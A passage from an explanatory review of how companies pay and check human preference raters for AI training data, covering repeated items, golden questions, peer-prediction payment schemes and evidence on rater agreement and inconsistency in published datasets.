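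All of these rates come from theory and are supported by simulation; no raters worked under the two contracts. The simulations started with one set of assumptions about effort, attitudes to risk and the value of good labels, then varied them. In the main setting, the gap under linear pay was about 0.0123/n, compared with an ideal payoff for the company of about 0.30. With 50 repeated items, that is a loss of 0.08 per cent. Calculating the best bonus for the same case gives a loss of about 0.26 per cent, roughly three times as much, though a company could reasonably ignore either loss.

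The choice of check matters more. In the same setting, replacing the repeats with expert checks on items that split people 80 to 20 would raise the loss under linear pay from 0.08 to nearly 4 per cent. Liu, Wang and colleagues express this through the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

At the best effort level in the simulations, η = 0.94, a repeated item provides about 45 times as much information as one of these expert checks. The gap under linear pay is inversely proportional to I × n, so 50 repeated items shrink it as much as more than 2,000 expert checks would.

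### Raters with different costs

So far the company has known exactly how costly care is to the rater. A company with thousands of raters does not. The two contracts from the example treat people with different costs very differently:

| Cost of full care to the rater | Care chosen with a $10 bonus | Care chosen at 74 cents a pair |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| $8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| $10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
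| $12 | 0 | 0.76 |
| $15 | 0 | 0.61 |

Raters who find the bonus worth pursuing all take nearly the same care, and the rest take none. Under linear pay, every rater takes some care, but the amount varies widely. Liu, Cai and colleagues make the related point that the bonus gives the company more control over the effort level, although linear pay closes the gap faster.

A company that can identify and drop raters who fail the check may prefer the bonus, because it sharply separates careful raters from careless ones. If a company trains on every label, even those from raters who fail, the guessers do more damage, and linear pay looks safer.

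### When effort has only a few levels

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, reach the opposite conclusion about binary and linear contracts. In their model, a worker chooses from a finite list of actions, and the employer sees n noisy signals of the choice. Under the best binary contract, the gap shrinks exponentially as n grows, as fast as under any contract. It shrinks much more slowly under linear contracts.

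Suppose a rater can choose only half care (η = 0.5) or full care (η = 1). The company repeats 50 items and pays $10 for 42 or more consistent pairs. With full care the rater practically never misses the bonus, and with half care the rater gets it 8 per cent of the time. Full care costs the rater $7.50 more but adds about $9.20 to the expected bonus, so the rater chooses it. The pay involves almost no risk, and the company wastes almost nothing. If the rater could choose any level of care, the best response to the same offer would be about η = 0.81.

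The pass mark in this example is lenient, since a fully careful rater would average more than 49 consistent pairs. Frick and colleagues show that leniency is essential to the result. With plenty of data, waste comes mainly from diligent workers missing the bonus by bad luck, so the employer should set the lowest pass mark that still deters slacking. They note that this fits what firms do, since in a 1998 survey, firms that paid bonuses most often said that at least three-quarters of their workers got one.

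The exponential rate depends on how easily the employer can tell the desired action from the most similar action that takes less effort. Frick and colleagues measure this with the KL divergence between the signals that the two actions produce. Once there are many repeated items, each additional one cuts the gap by about 46 per cent for effort levels of 1 and 0.5, but by only about 5.5 per cent for levels of 1 and 0.9. The advantage disappears as the levels get closer together, and when effort is a continuous choice, the slower rates of Liu, Wang and colleagues apply.

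The continuous model seems to better describe a rater who works through a long queue, because even someone with only two habits, reading both answers properly or clicking at random, can decide how many items to treat each way. The finite model could still fit a rater who picks one habit for a whole session. Frick and colleagues extend their result to workers who rarely change their behaviour compared with the number of signals.

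They also warn that convergence rates don't show how well a scheme performs at any particular n. To address this, they work through an example with two actions and normally distributed signals, in which a lenient bonus comes close to the ideal at moderate values of n and clearly beats linear pay.

The disagreement disappears if the rater doesn't mind risk. Such a rater cares only about average pay, so the company can get the ideal result with any number of checks, even one. In the running example, it could repeat a single item and pay $37.20 extra for a consistent pair, with base pay set correspondingly low. That contract has two pay levels and is also linear in the share of checks passed. Raters who depend on the income would presumably hate this contract.

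### Golden questions

An expert check is more informative when the comparison has an obvious answer. If nearly everyone, including the expert, prefers the same answer, c is close to 1. This is why the company hides golden questions, which are items with a known, clear answer, among the ordinary ones.

Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that golden questions need two properties. They should have certain answers, so that a wrong response is evidence of carelessness and not of an unusual opinion. They should also look like the other items, because raters who can spot them will be careful only on those. They suggest finding such items by running a reward model over the unlabelled data, keeping the comparisons on which it is most confident, and having experts remove any unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90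 per cent of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most confident.

They compared realistic golden questions with the instructed items common in surveys, which tell the respondent which option to select. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers for nine items, two of which were golden questions. For 45 raters, the golden questions looked like any other item. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence that revealed the check and named the answer to pick. Everyone received base pay, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus of half that amount.

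| Type of golden question | Accuracy on ordinary items, passed both | Accuracy on ordinary items, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The experiment measured how well each type of item separates careful raters from careless ones. It did not test whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because every group could earn it. The advantage of the realistic items is also uncertain. If ten raters in each group failed, the four-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about seven points, so chance alone could easily produce it. The seven ordinary items were also fairly clear cases, chosen so that a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90 per cent. Raters might have performed differently on close comparisons.

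The two properties can also conflict. In a dataset full of close calls, a comparison with an obvious answer stands out, and a quick skim may be enough to get it right. A rater could then pass by skimming every comparison. Using more golden questions helps a little. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend from a few tens to a hundred, partly because raters can beat a small set by sharing the answers.

A similar check is possible for unpaid raters. *Users as Annotators* shows users answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and treats a preference for the better model's answer as a sign of attention. Each comparison is a weak golden question, since the better model usually but not always gives the better answer. Because these users have no contract that could tie pay to the check, it can only be used to filter or weight their labels afterward.

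### Careless habits that pass

The case for repeated items assumes that careless raters guess at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer spends no more effort than a guesser and gives the same label every time. Suppose a rater judges a share η of items with care and uses this rule for the rest. The rule never contradicts itself, while careful judgements do so with probability δ/2, so

P(consistent pair) = 1 − ηδ/2

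With δ = 0.02, the rater is consistent on 100 per cent of pairs with no care and on 99 per cent with full care, so the marginal incentive for care is slightly negative. Both the bonus for 45 pairs and the payment for each pair would fully reward the habit of picking the longer answer, and the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher.

If the company swaps the order of the answers when it repeats an item, a rater who always picks the first one will contradict themselves every time, but a rater who always picks the longer one will still look consistent. Golden questions can expose this second habit, but only if the shorter answer is better on enough of them. Expert checks also expose it to some extent, because this rater will agree with the expert only as often as the expert chooses the longer answer. A company that relies on repeated items therefore still needs a few checks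 that compare the rater's choices with someone else's judgment.

Copying a language model's choices is harder to catch. If the model usually picks the same answer twice, the rater will look consistent. The rater will also do well on golden questions chosen because a reward model was confident about them, since those questions are probably easy for other models too.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study this problem for raters who officially work with an AI assistant. The assistant suggests a label, and the rater can accept it or put effort into checking it. Effort improves the result only when the assistant is wrong. Suppose that catching a share e of the assistant's mistakes takes effort that costs the rater the equivalent of e²/2 in money, and that the company pays R for each correct label. The rater then chooses e = R × the assistant's error rate.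 To get the rater to catch half the mistakes, the company must pay 5 per correct label if the assistant errs on one item in ten, and 50 if it errs on one in a hundred.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any formula where pay cannot be negative and depends only on which labels are correct, the expected payment for any fixed level of effort grows without limit as the assistant improves. They include golden questions and agreement checks in this result.

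Their remedy is to plant errors in the assistant's suggestions. The company knows the right label for a small, random share of items. On these, it replaces the assistant's suggestion with a wrong one and pays a bonus to raters who correct it. With errors planted on 5 per cent of items and a bonus of 10, the rater in the example again chooses e = 0.5, however accurate the assistant normally is, and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per item. The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's natural mistakes, or raters will learn to recognise them. The company can also reuse real mistakes that earlier raters corrected, if it has collected enough of them.

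Some raters consult a chatbot even when the rules forbid it, as Wang and colleagues' guidelines did. The remedy is harder to apply to these raters because the company doesn't control what the chatbot suggests. It would have to find comparisons that current models get wrong and people get right. Yin and colleagues consider this less satisfactory even for official assistants, because adding such items changes the mix of data the company collects.

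## Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Golden questions require a known answer, and repeating items doesn't catch raters who are careless in the same way each time. Developers often collect several judgements of each item, so they could instead pay raters according to how their reports relate to one another, which economists call peer prediction. This method needs no answer key, so it can cover every item instead of a small sample. The theory assumes that raters care about their pay and effort, but not about how the finished model behaves.

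### Why paying for a match punishes dissent

The simplest scheme, agreement pay, gives a rater 1 if their label matches another rater's on the same item and 0 otherwise. Suppose two careful raters each see an answer as good or bad, with these probabilities.

| | Other rater sees "good" | Other rater sees "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater sees "good" | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Rater sees "bad" | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

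If a rater sees "bad", the chance that the other rater does too is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. If the other rater is honest, saying "bad" therefore earns 0.33 on average, while saying "good" earns 0.67. A rater who says "good" every time, without reading anything, averages 0.82 per item, compared with 0.76 for reading carefully and answering honestly, and if both raters always say "good", each earns 1 per item.

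A rater who saw "bad" can expect to earn less by reporting it here because "bad" is rare. If the four probabilities were 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, an honest report of "bad" would match the other rater's 80 per cent of the time. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so paying for agreement would encourage the buyer to hide it.

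### Scoring the belief behind a report

Their remedy treats each report as a forecast of another rater's report. In the example, the chance that the other rater will say "bad" is 33 per cent if the first rater saw "bad" and 15 per cent if the first rater saw "good". The company calculates these forecasts, so raters only have to report what they saw. It pays them using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome.

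| Rater's report | Score if the other says "good" | Score if the other says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.16 | −1.92 |
| "Bad" | −0.41 | −1.10 |

A rater who sees "bad" has a 2/3 chance of being scored from the first column and a 1/3 chance of being scored from the second. An honest report of "bad" therefore earns −0.64 on average, and a report of "good" earns −0.75. The company can add a constant to every score to make the payments positive without changing which report is best.

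It can also multiply the scores to encourage effort, but the multiplier may have to be large. When scored against an honest rater, a rater who judges carefully and reports honestly averages −0.456, while one who always says "good" averages −0.476. If judging an item carefully costs the rater the equivalent of 10 cents, each unit of score must be worth more than $5 to make the effort worthwhile.

The method assumes that the company knows the probabilities in the first table and that raters hold the same beliefs about them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It offers a proof that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for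 differences in belief.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoid the need to know these probabilities. Their scheme rewards agreement on the same item and subtracts the agreement that would be expected across unrelated items. In its simplest form,

pay = 1 if the rater's label matches another rater's label on the same item, minus 1 if it matches that person's label on an unrelated item

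Suppose the other rater is honest. A rater who sees "bad" and says so matches 33 per cent of the time on the same item and 18 per cent on an unrelated one, and earns the difference, an average of +0.15. Saying "good" instead earns an average of 0.67 − 0.82, or −0.15. Always saying "good" or tossing a coin earns nothing on average.

Careful, honest raters average 0.055 per item. If two raters have effort levels η and η′ and toss a coin for the remaining items, each averages

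0.055 × η × η′

because a coin toss by either rater removes any link between the label and the item. The marginal incentive for care is therefore proportional to the other rater's effort.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can earn more by changing their own behaviour alone. This equilibrium also pays raters the most. The proof assumes that every item is either good or bad, that careful raters are right at least half the time, and that raters judge several items without knowing whom the company will compare them with. The payments must also be large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

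Under these assumptions, the average pay for two careful raters of equal accuracy a is

2 × (2a − 1)² × share of good items × share of bad items

The running example corresponds to raters who are right 86 per cent of the time when 94 per cent of answers are good. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, the same raters would earn 0.26 per item, almost five times as much. A company using this scheme can therefore give raters more reason to be careful by choosing a balanced set of items. In simulations of a related scheme, *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) found that honest raters tended to earn less on subjective questions than on factual ones.

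*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts the idea to pairwise comparisons, with each rater comparing only one pair. The payment relies on the assumption that if people tend to prefer answer A to answer B, they also choose A over a third answer C more often than they choose B over C. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy.

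### Agreement without effort

Even under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, raters have no reason to try if nobody else does (η′ = 0), because care then earns them nothing. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, note that peer prediction always has an equilibrium in which the reports contain no information. They also acknowledge the concern that otherwise honest people might start misreporting to raise their pay.

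A small drop in how carefully raters work can start a collapse. Suppose the company pays $2 per unit, and judging an item carefully costs a rater 10 cents. If everyone else is fully careful, care earns the rater an extra 11 cents per item. If the others judge only 80 per cent of items carefully, it earns an extra 8.8 cents, so the rater does better by guessing, which lowers the reward for everyone else's care.

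Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance of being compared with a trusted, careful rater makes full effort essentially the only equilibrium, but the payments may have to be very large. If 5 per cent of comparisons involve a trusted rater and everyone else guesses, the company must pay about $36 per unit to cover the 10-cent cost of effort. It could reduce base pay to offset this, but a single label could still raise or lower a rater's earnings by $36.

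Miller and colleagues' method has a more tempting bad equilibrium. If everyone says "good", each report scores −0.16, while honest raters average −0.46. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show how to adjust the method so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing which raters to compare only after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder to organise. The company can also charge each rater an amount equal to someone else's score. Payments then sum to zero, so raters cannot all gain by colluding.

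None of these formulas distinguishes agreement about quality from agreement about something irrelevant. Suppose half of all answers exceed 300 words, and every rater calls those answers "good" and the rest "bad". Two raters then always agree on the same item and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays each of them 0.5 per item, about nine times what honest raters earn in the running example. Their proof excludes this strategy because it assumes that raters' labels can be related only through the item's true quality. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) give the example of graders who base their reports on an essay's first word, and they consider such behaviour impossible to rule out fully. Raters who all consulted the same language model could coordinate in a similar way without communicating.

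### How the shared cutoff drifts

The schemes so far treat a rater's impression as either "good" or "bad". Frongillo and colleagues show that when impressions vary by degrees, raters whose impressions fall near the cutoff between the two labels can gain by switching their labels, even under schemes that reward honesty when there are only two possible impressions.

In their main example, an impression is the answer's quality plus the rater's own error, both drawn from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the company announces a cutoff of 0.1 and pays raters for agreeing. A rater with an impression of 0.11 is supposed to say "good". But on average half of an impression's distance from zero comes from the rater's own error, so the best estimate of another rater's impression is 0.055, which is below the cutoff. The other rater will say "good" only 48.5 per cent of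 the time, so "bad" pays better.

"Bad" pays better for every impression below 0.2. If raters all adopted 0.2 as their cutoff, the best response would be 0.4. Even if the shared cutoff moves only a tenth of the way towards the best response in each round, the share of answers labelled "good" falls from 47 per cent to 24 per cent after 24 rounds and to below 0.1 per cent after 40. A cutoff that starts below zero keeps falling until everyone says "good". The cutoff moves more slowly when raters are more consistent. If quality accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in impressions, the best response to a cutoff of 0.1 would be only 0.11.

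Subtracting chance agreement reverses the drift. Suppose raters say "good" above a cutoff of 1, which 24 per cent of impressions exceed. A rater whose impression is exactly 1 expects another rater to say "good" 34 per cent of the time, so saying "good" earns 0.34 − 0.24 = +0.10 and saying "bad" earns −0.10. Some raters below the cutoff also gain by saying "good", so the best response is to lower the cutoff to 0.27. As raters keep adjusting, the cutoff moves towards zero.

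To state the general condition, let F(τ) be the share of all impressions below a cutoff τ. Let G(τ) be the chance that another rater's impression is below τ when one's own impression is exactly τ. A rater at the cutoff earns the same from either label when

- G(τ) = 1/2, under agreement pay
- G(τ) = F(τ), under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme.

Suppose raters with higher impressions always expect more approval from others. The cutoff is then stable if the left side minus the right side falls as τ rises, because after a small increase in τ, raters at the new cutoff do better by reporting "good", which brings the cutoff back down. Under agreement pay, G usually rises with τ, so a small shift in the cutoff grows.

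With normally distributed impressions, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme has only one stable cutoff, the median, so half of all labels end up as "good" whatever standard the company announces. In the running example, honest raters call 82 per cent of answers good, but raters with impressions just above the cutoff would gain by saying "bad", and the share of "good" labels would fall towards half. More complicated distributions can give the company more choice. If quality falls into three clearly separated groups, the scheme has two stable cutoffs. Agreement pay can also have a stable cutoff if there are two such groups.

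Frongillo and colleagues recommend letting raters choose among more grades than the final label needs. Suppose raters are somewhat more consistent than before, with an error variance half that of quality. If they choose among three grades, and the company pays for exact matches minus chance matches, stable cutoffs form near −0.5 and +0.5. The company can then accept 34 per cent of answers by counting only the top grade as "good", or 66 per cent by counting the top two. With noisier raters, the three grades can collapse into two. Four grades then work better if the company also rewards matches between neighbouring grades.

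These results come from theory and numerical simulation. They assume raters learn which reports pay best, so they do not show how quickly the cutoff would move in a real rating project.

### Tests with people and peer graders

People can quickly learn to exploit such payments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers play a repeated peer-prediction game. Each player received a binary signal and submitted a report of it, and the screen showed what each combination of reports would pay. Players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay reported more honestly.

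Lehmann notes that the design favoured fixed pay because players had many rounds in which to coordinate and reporting the signal took no effort. A rater who has to read two long answers needs a reason to do so, which fixed pay does not provide.

Other experiments told people that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann concludes that this works well. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who answered a hypothetical question about donating their earnings offered 77 per cent on average. Those who were told that honesty would pay offered 47 per cent, close to the 44 per cent given by people who donated real money. The formula was the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of everyone else's. The result mainly shows that people believed the claim about honesty. That claim is true only if others are honest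 and the method's assumptions hold. There is less evidence for the formula itself, though in another of their experiments, people who saw running scores without any such claim became less likely to say they recognised made-up names as the survey went on.

Peer grading, in which students mark each other's work, resembles preference rating more closely. Several people judge each piece on a coarse scale, and the instructor cannot check everything. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested peer-prediction schemes in this setting with simulated students and real data. Most of the schemes did poorly at rewarding individuals fairly for the quality of their reports, and those that did best at this were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting.

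Chance may explain part of the problem. In the running example, a careful rater's average pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme is 0.055 per item, but the standard deviation is 0.54. After 100 items, a rater who always said "good" would earn at least as much as a careful one about a quarter of the time. Raising the pay per unit would not help, because it would increase the standard deviation in the same proportion as the average.

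In *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2023) cite Burrell and Schoenebeck's result as evidence that standard peer-prediction rewards do not accurately reflect graders' effort. They instead estimate effort with a statistical model in which each grade comes either from a careful reading, with some bias and error, or from a low-effort distribution centred mostly on the class average. The model also treats whole-number grades as rounded from more precise judgments, so careful graders can give an essay worth 3.51 either a 3 or a 4 without either group looking unreliable.

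They tested the model on four offerings of a university course, each with about 120 students and between 6,088 and 7,068 peer grades. Modelling effort and modelling rounding each improved predictions of grades that were not used to fit the model. Teaching assistants had also checked several hundred essays in each offering, so the system did not depend only on agreement between students.

Researchers disagree about whether such checks are a better use of resources than peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks against known answers too wasteful at the scale needed, while *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) is subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

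### Unusual but good answers

The payment formulas suggest another problem for preference data, although the experiments above did not test for it. Suppose a model gives a correct proof by an unfamiliar method. A careful rater follows the argument and thinks it is good, but expects only 40 per cent of other raters to approve. Agreement pay gives this rater an average of 0.40 for saying "good" and 0.60 for saying "bad".

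The rater also earns more by lying under the two remedies. In the running example, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays 0.40 − 0.82 = −0.42 for "good", the honest report, and +0.42 for "bad". Miller and colleagues' logarithmic scores average −1.22 for "good" and −0.82 for "bad". Both remedies reward honesty when raters know only their own impression, but here the rater also knows something about how others will react to this particular answer. Miller and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it to that of "yes-men", who report what they think the boss believes.

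For a rater who can predict others' reactions, "good" pays better only above a certain level of expected approval.

| Payment scheme | Approval the rater must expect from others |
|---|---|
| Agreement pay | 50% |
| Miller and colleagues' logarithmic score | 77% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme | 82% |

The remedies make it safer to report a rare "bad" impression, but they also make it riskier to defend an answer that others may dislike. As a result, unusual but good answers will probably receive too many "bad" labels, and fluent answers with a hidden mistake will probably receive too many "good" ones. Collecting more labels would not correct this shared bias. A reward model trained on the labels would underrate unusual answers, and the data would no longer show the original disagreement.

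Miller and colleagues suggest asking separate questions about anything that might help raters predict one another's reports. For the proof, a company could ask whether each step is valid and, separately, whether the explanation is easy to follow. This would help if raters who disagree about the style can still agree about the logic. If only one rater in ten can follow the proof, that rater still earns more by giving the answer the other nine will give. All three schemes reward raters for taking enough care to see what most others see, but reporting something most others miss can lower a rater's pay.

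## What preference data show about effort and consistency

The payment schemes in the last two sections are useful only if raters are careless often enough to harm the data. Most preference datasets record effort only indirectly, through how often raters agree with one another and, much less often, whether a rater gives the same answer twice.

### Agreement between raters

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

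kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the peer-prediction example, two careful raters agreed on 76 per cent of answers. But each called 82 per cent of answers good, so they would have agreed on 70 per cent by chance, and their kappa is only 0.19. If half the answers had been good and half bad, equally accurate raters would have had a kappa of 0.52. A low kappa can therefore reflect the choice of items rather than the raters' effort.

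Many datasets of graded scores include an agreement statistic that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It compares the average squared gap between two raters' scores on the same item with the average squared gap between scores on unrelated items.

| Dataset | Scores compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Helpfulness of one answer, early ratings | 0.465 |
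| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Helpfulness of one answer, final dataset | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Preference between two answers | 0.389 |
| MultiPref (2024) | Preference between two answers | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Preference between two answers | 0.890 |

The two preference figures for 2024 come from *Diverging Preferences*, which also found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39 per cent of pairs. The HelpSteer3 figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who report values above 0.8 for every part of their dataset. On their scale from −3 to +3, a kappa of 0.89 means that two raters' scores typically differ by about 0.9 points. With the same overall spread of scores, a kappa of 0.268 would mean a typical difference of 2.4 points.

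Some of the year's rise in agreement probably comes from discarding conflicting scores, so it doesn't show that raters became three times as careful. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that its team collected up to five ratings for each answer and kept only the three that agreed most closely, which helped raise kappa from 0.465 to 0.706. Such selection can produce agreement even from random ratings. If five raters choose between two labels by tossing coins, at least three always agree, so keeping the closest three gives a kappa of 1. Wang and colleagues selected scores in a similar way and also dropped the pairs with the widest disagreement. Their figure of 0.890 covers the 40,476 pairs in their dataset, so it probably partly reflects this cleaning, along with better raters and clearer guidelines.

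The lower figure for preferences in HelpSteer2 is also partly a result of how they were calculated. *Diverging Preferences* calculated each rater's preference by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. Subtraction combines the errors in both scores but removes any quality the two answers share. Suppose quality accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in scores and the rest is error, so two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.7. If the qualities of two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the raters' preferences have a correlation of only 0.54.

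Agreement on harm varies just as widely. In *DisaBench* (2026), four raters judged harms to disabled people. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.86 on the type of disability a prompt concerned and 0.63 on how harmful the prompt was. When pairs of raters labelled models' responses as harmful or safe, kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 raters scored responses on a five-point harm scale and reached an alpha of about 0.80. The scale had a separate level for refusals, which are easy to recognise, and this may have raised agreement.

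### Three reasons to disagree

The agreement rate on binary comparisons cannot show whether raters disagree because they are careless, because the answers are nearly equal, or because they want different things.

| Raters | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with their own earlier choice | Correct on a golden question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on 40% of items, all of which have a clear answer | 68% | 68% | 80% |
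| Judge carefully, but each close call has an 80% chance of going to the better answer | 68% | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| Judge carefully, with a lasting 80–20 split in what they want | 68% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

The first two rows assume that raters guess or judge afresh when they see an item again. A developer who measures only agreement would treat all three groups alike, although better pay could help the first, more ratings per item would help the second, and the third needs a decision about whose preferences should count. Repeated items identify the third group. Golden questions, which Liu and colleagues tested on 90 people, separate the first group from the second.

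*DisaBench* shows signs of the third kind of disagreement. Its raters' median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. That pattern could come from some raters scoring more severely than others, which a statistical correction can remove. However, each rater gave the highest scores to categories related to their own disability. Removing that pattern would discard knowledge that the project recruited them to provide.

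### Raters who contradict themselves

People may also answer without having a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws this idea from research on opinion surveys. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some issues people's answers changed almost at random between interviews. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Other research found that people often form a preference on the spot, so the wording of a question affects their answers.

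Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had given the same model's identical answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

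Researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four more looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real preference that had not settled. These classifications depended on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, they do not show what share of all ratings is meaningless.

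It is harder to say how common such contradictions are. One appendix of the paper starts from 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored very similar content at least 15 points apart. Another, using the same thresholds for similarity and difference, counts 24,138 pairs, or 55 per cent of all similar pairs. The larger count seems to be based only on how similar the prompts are. If so, it includes different answers to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently.

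The evidence on wording is easier to interpret. It comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent.

| Pair of prompts | Average ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
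| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Random clicking cannot explain most of this. A rater clicking at random on a 100-point scale would score any two prompts more than 30 points apart 49 per cent of the time. Only 5 per cent of raters differed that much on the Goldman Sachs pair, so no more than about one in ten can have been clicking at random. The others who changed their scores on the reactor or the app were probably unsure, or noticed a difference in wording that Ghafouri and colleagues thought unimportant. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and "ignoring alarms" may reasonably sound worse to some people than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

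The table also shows that averaging can remove some kinds of inconsistency but not others. On the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores substantially, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, one wording scored 15 points higher on average. Hiring more raters would have made the estimate of that gap more precise, but it would not have reduced the gap.

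### Do inconsistent raters change the harm labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters from *PluriHarms* flips the majority harm label on 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points, but the details support a weaker conclusion.

For this analysis, inconsistency does not mean giving different answers to the same question. Each rater saw each prompt once. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

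inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for random sets of prompts scored by the same rater

They read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also reflect real differences in harm between prompts on the same theme. Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts at every level from benign to clearly dangerous. Suppose one rater gives five self-harm prompts a score of 85 each, and another gives them 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90 as the requests become more dangerous. The first has a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent. The second may have read the prompts more carefully, but their scores have a variance of 584, and their ratio is close to 1 if their scores on other topics vary about as much.

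The same example casts doubt on the claim that inconsistent raters are too permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating. But the first rater above is stricter and also more "consistent", because scores that are all near the top within a harmful theme have little room to vary. So the measure itself could produce part of the correlation.

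The 13-point figure is the gap between raters below the median inconsistency ratio and raters above it. If the two groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent half moves the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the label on 17 prompts, compared with using everyone. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Out of 150 prompts, these are 11 and 7 per cent. Adding them gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, which is close to the published figure, but only the first number describes what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. (The shares would be larger if the analysis left out some prompts.)

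Using a random half of the raters might also have changed many labels. Li and colleagues chose prompts to emphasise borderline cases, and 64 per cent of the prompts come from the three middle levels of their 11-level scale. When raters are almost evenly split, a small change in the panel can change the majority. If 52 of 100 raters score a prompt above 50, a random 50 of the 100 will reach the opposite majority about a third of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many labels a random half would flip, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

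The study also found that the theme of the prompt explained more than four times as much of the variation in the ratio as the rater's identity. Raters did not divide into a good group and a bad one, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. If the ratio does measure something undesirable, clearer questions about the difficult themes would probably help more than dismissing raters.

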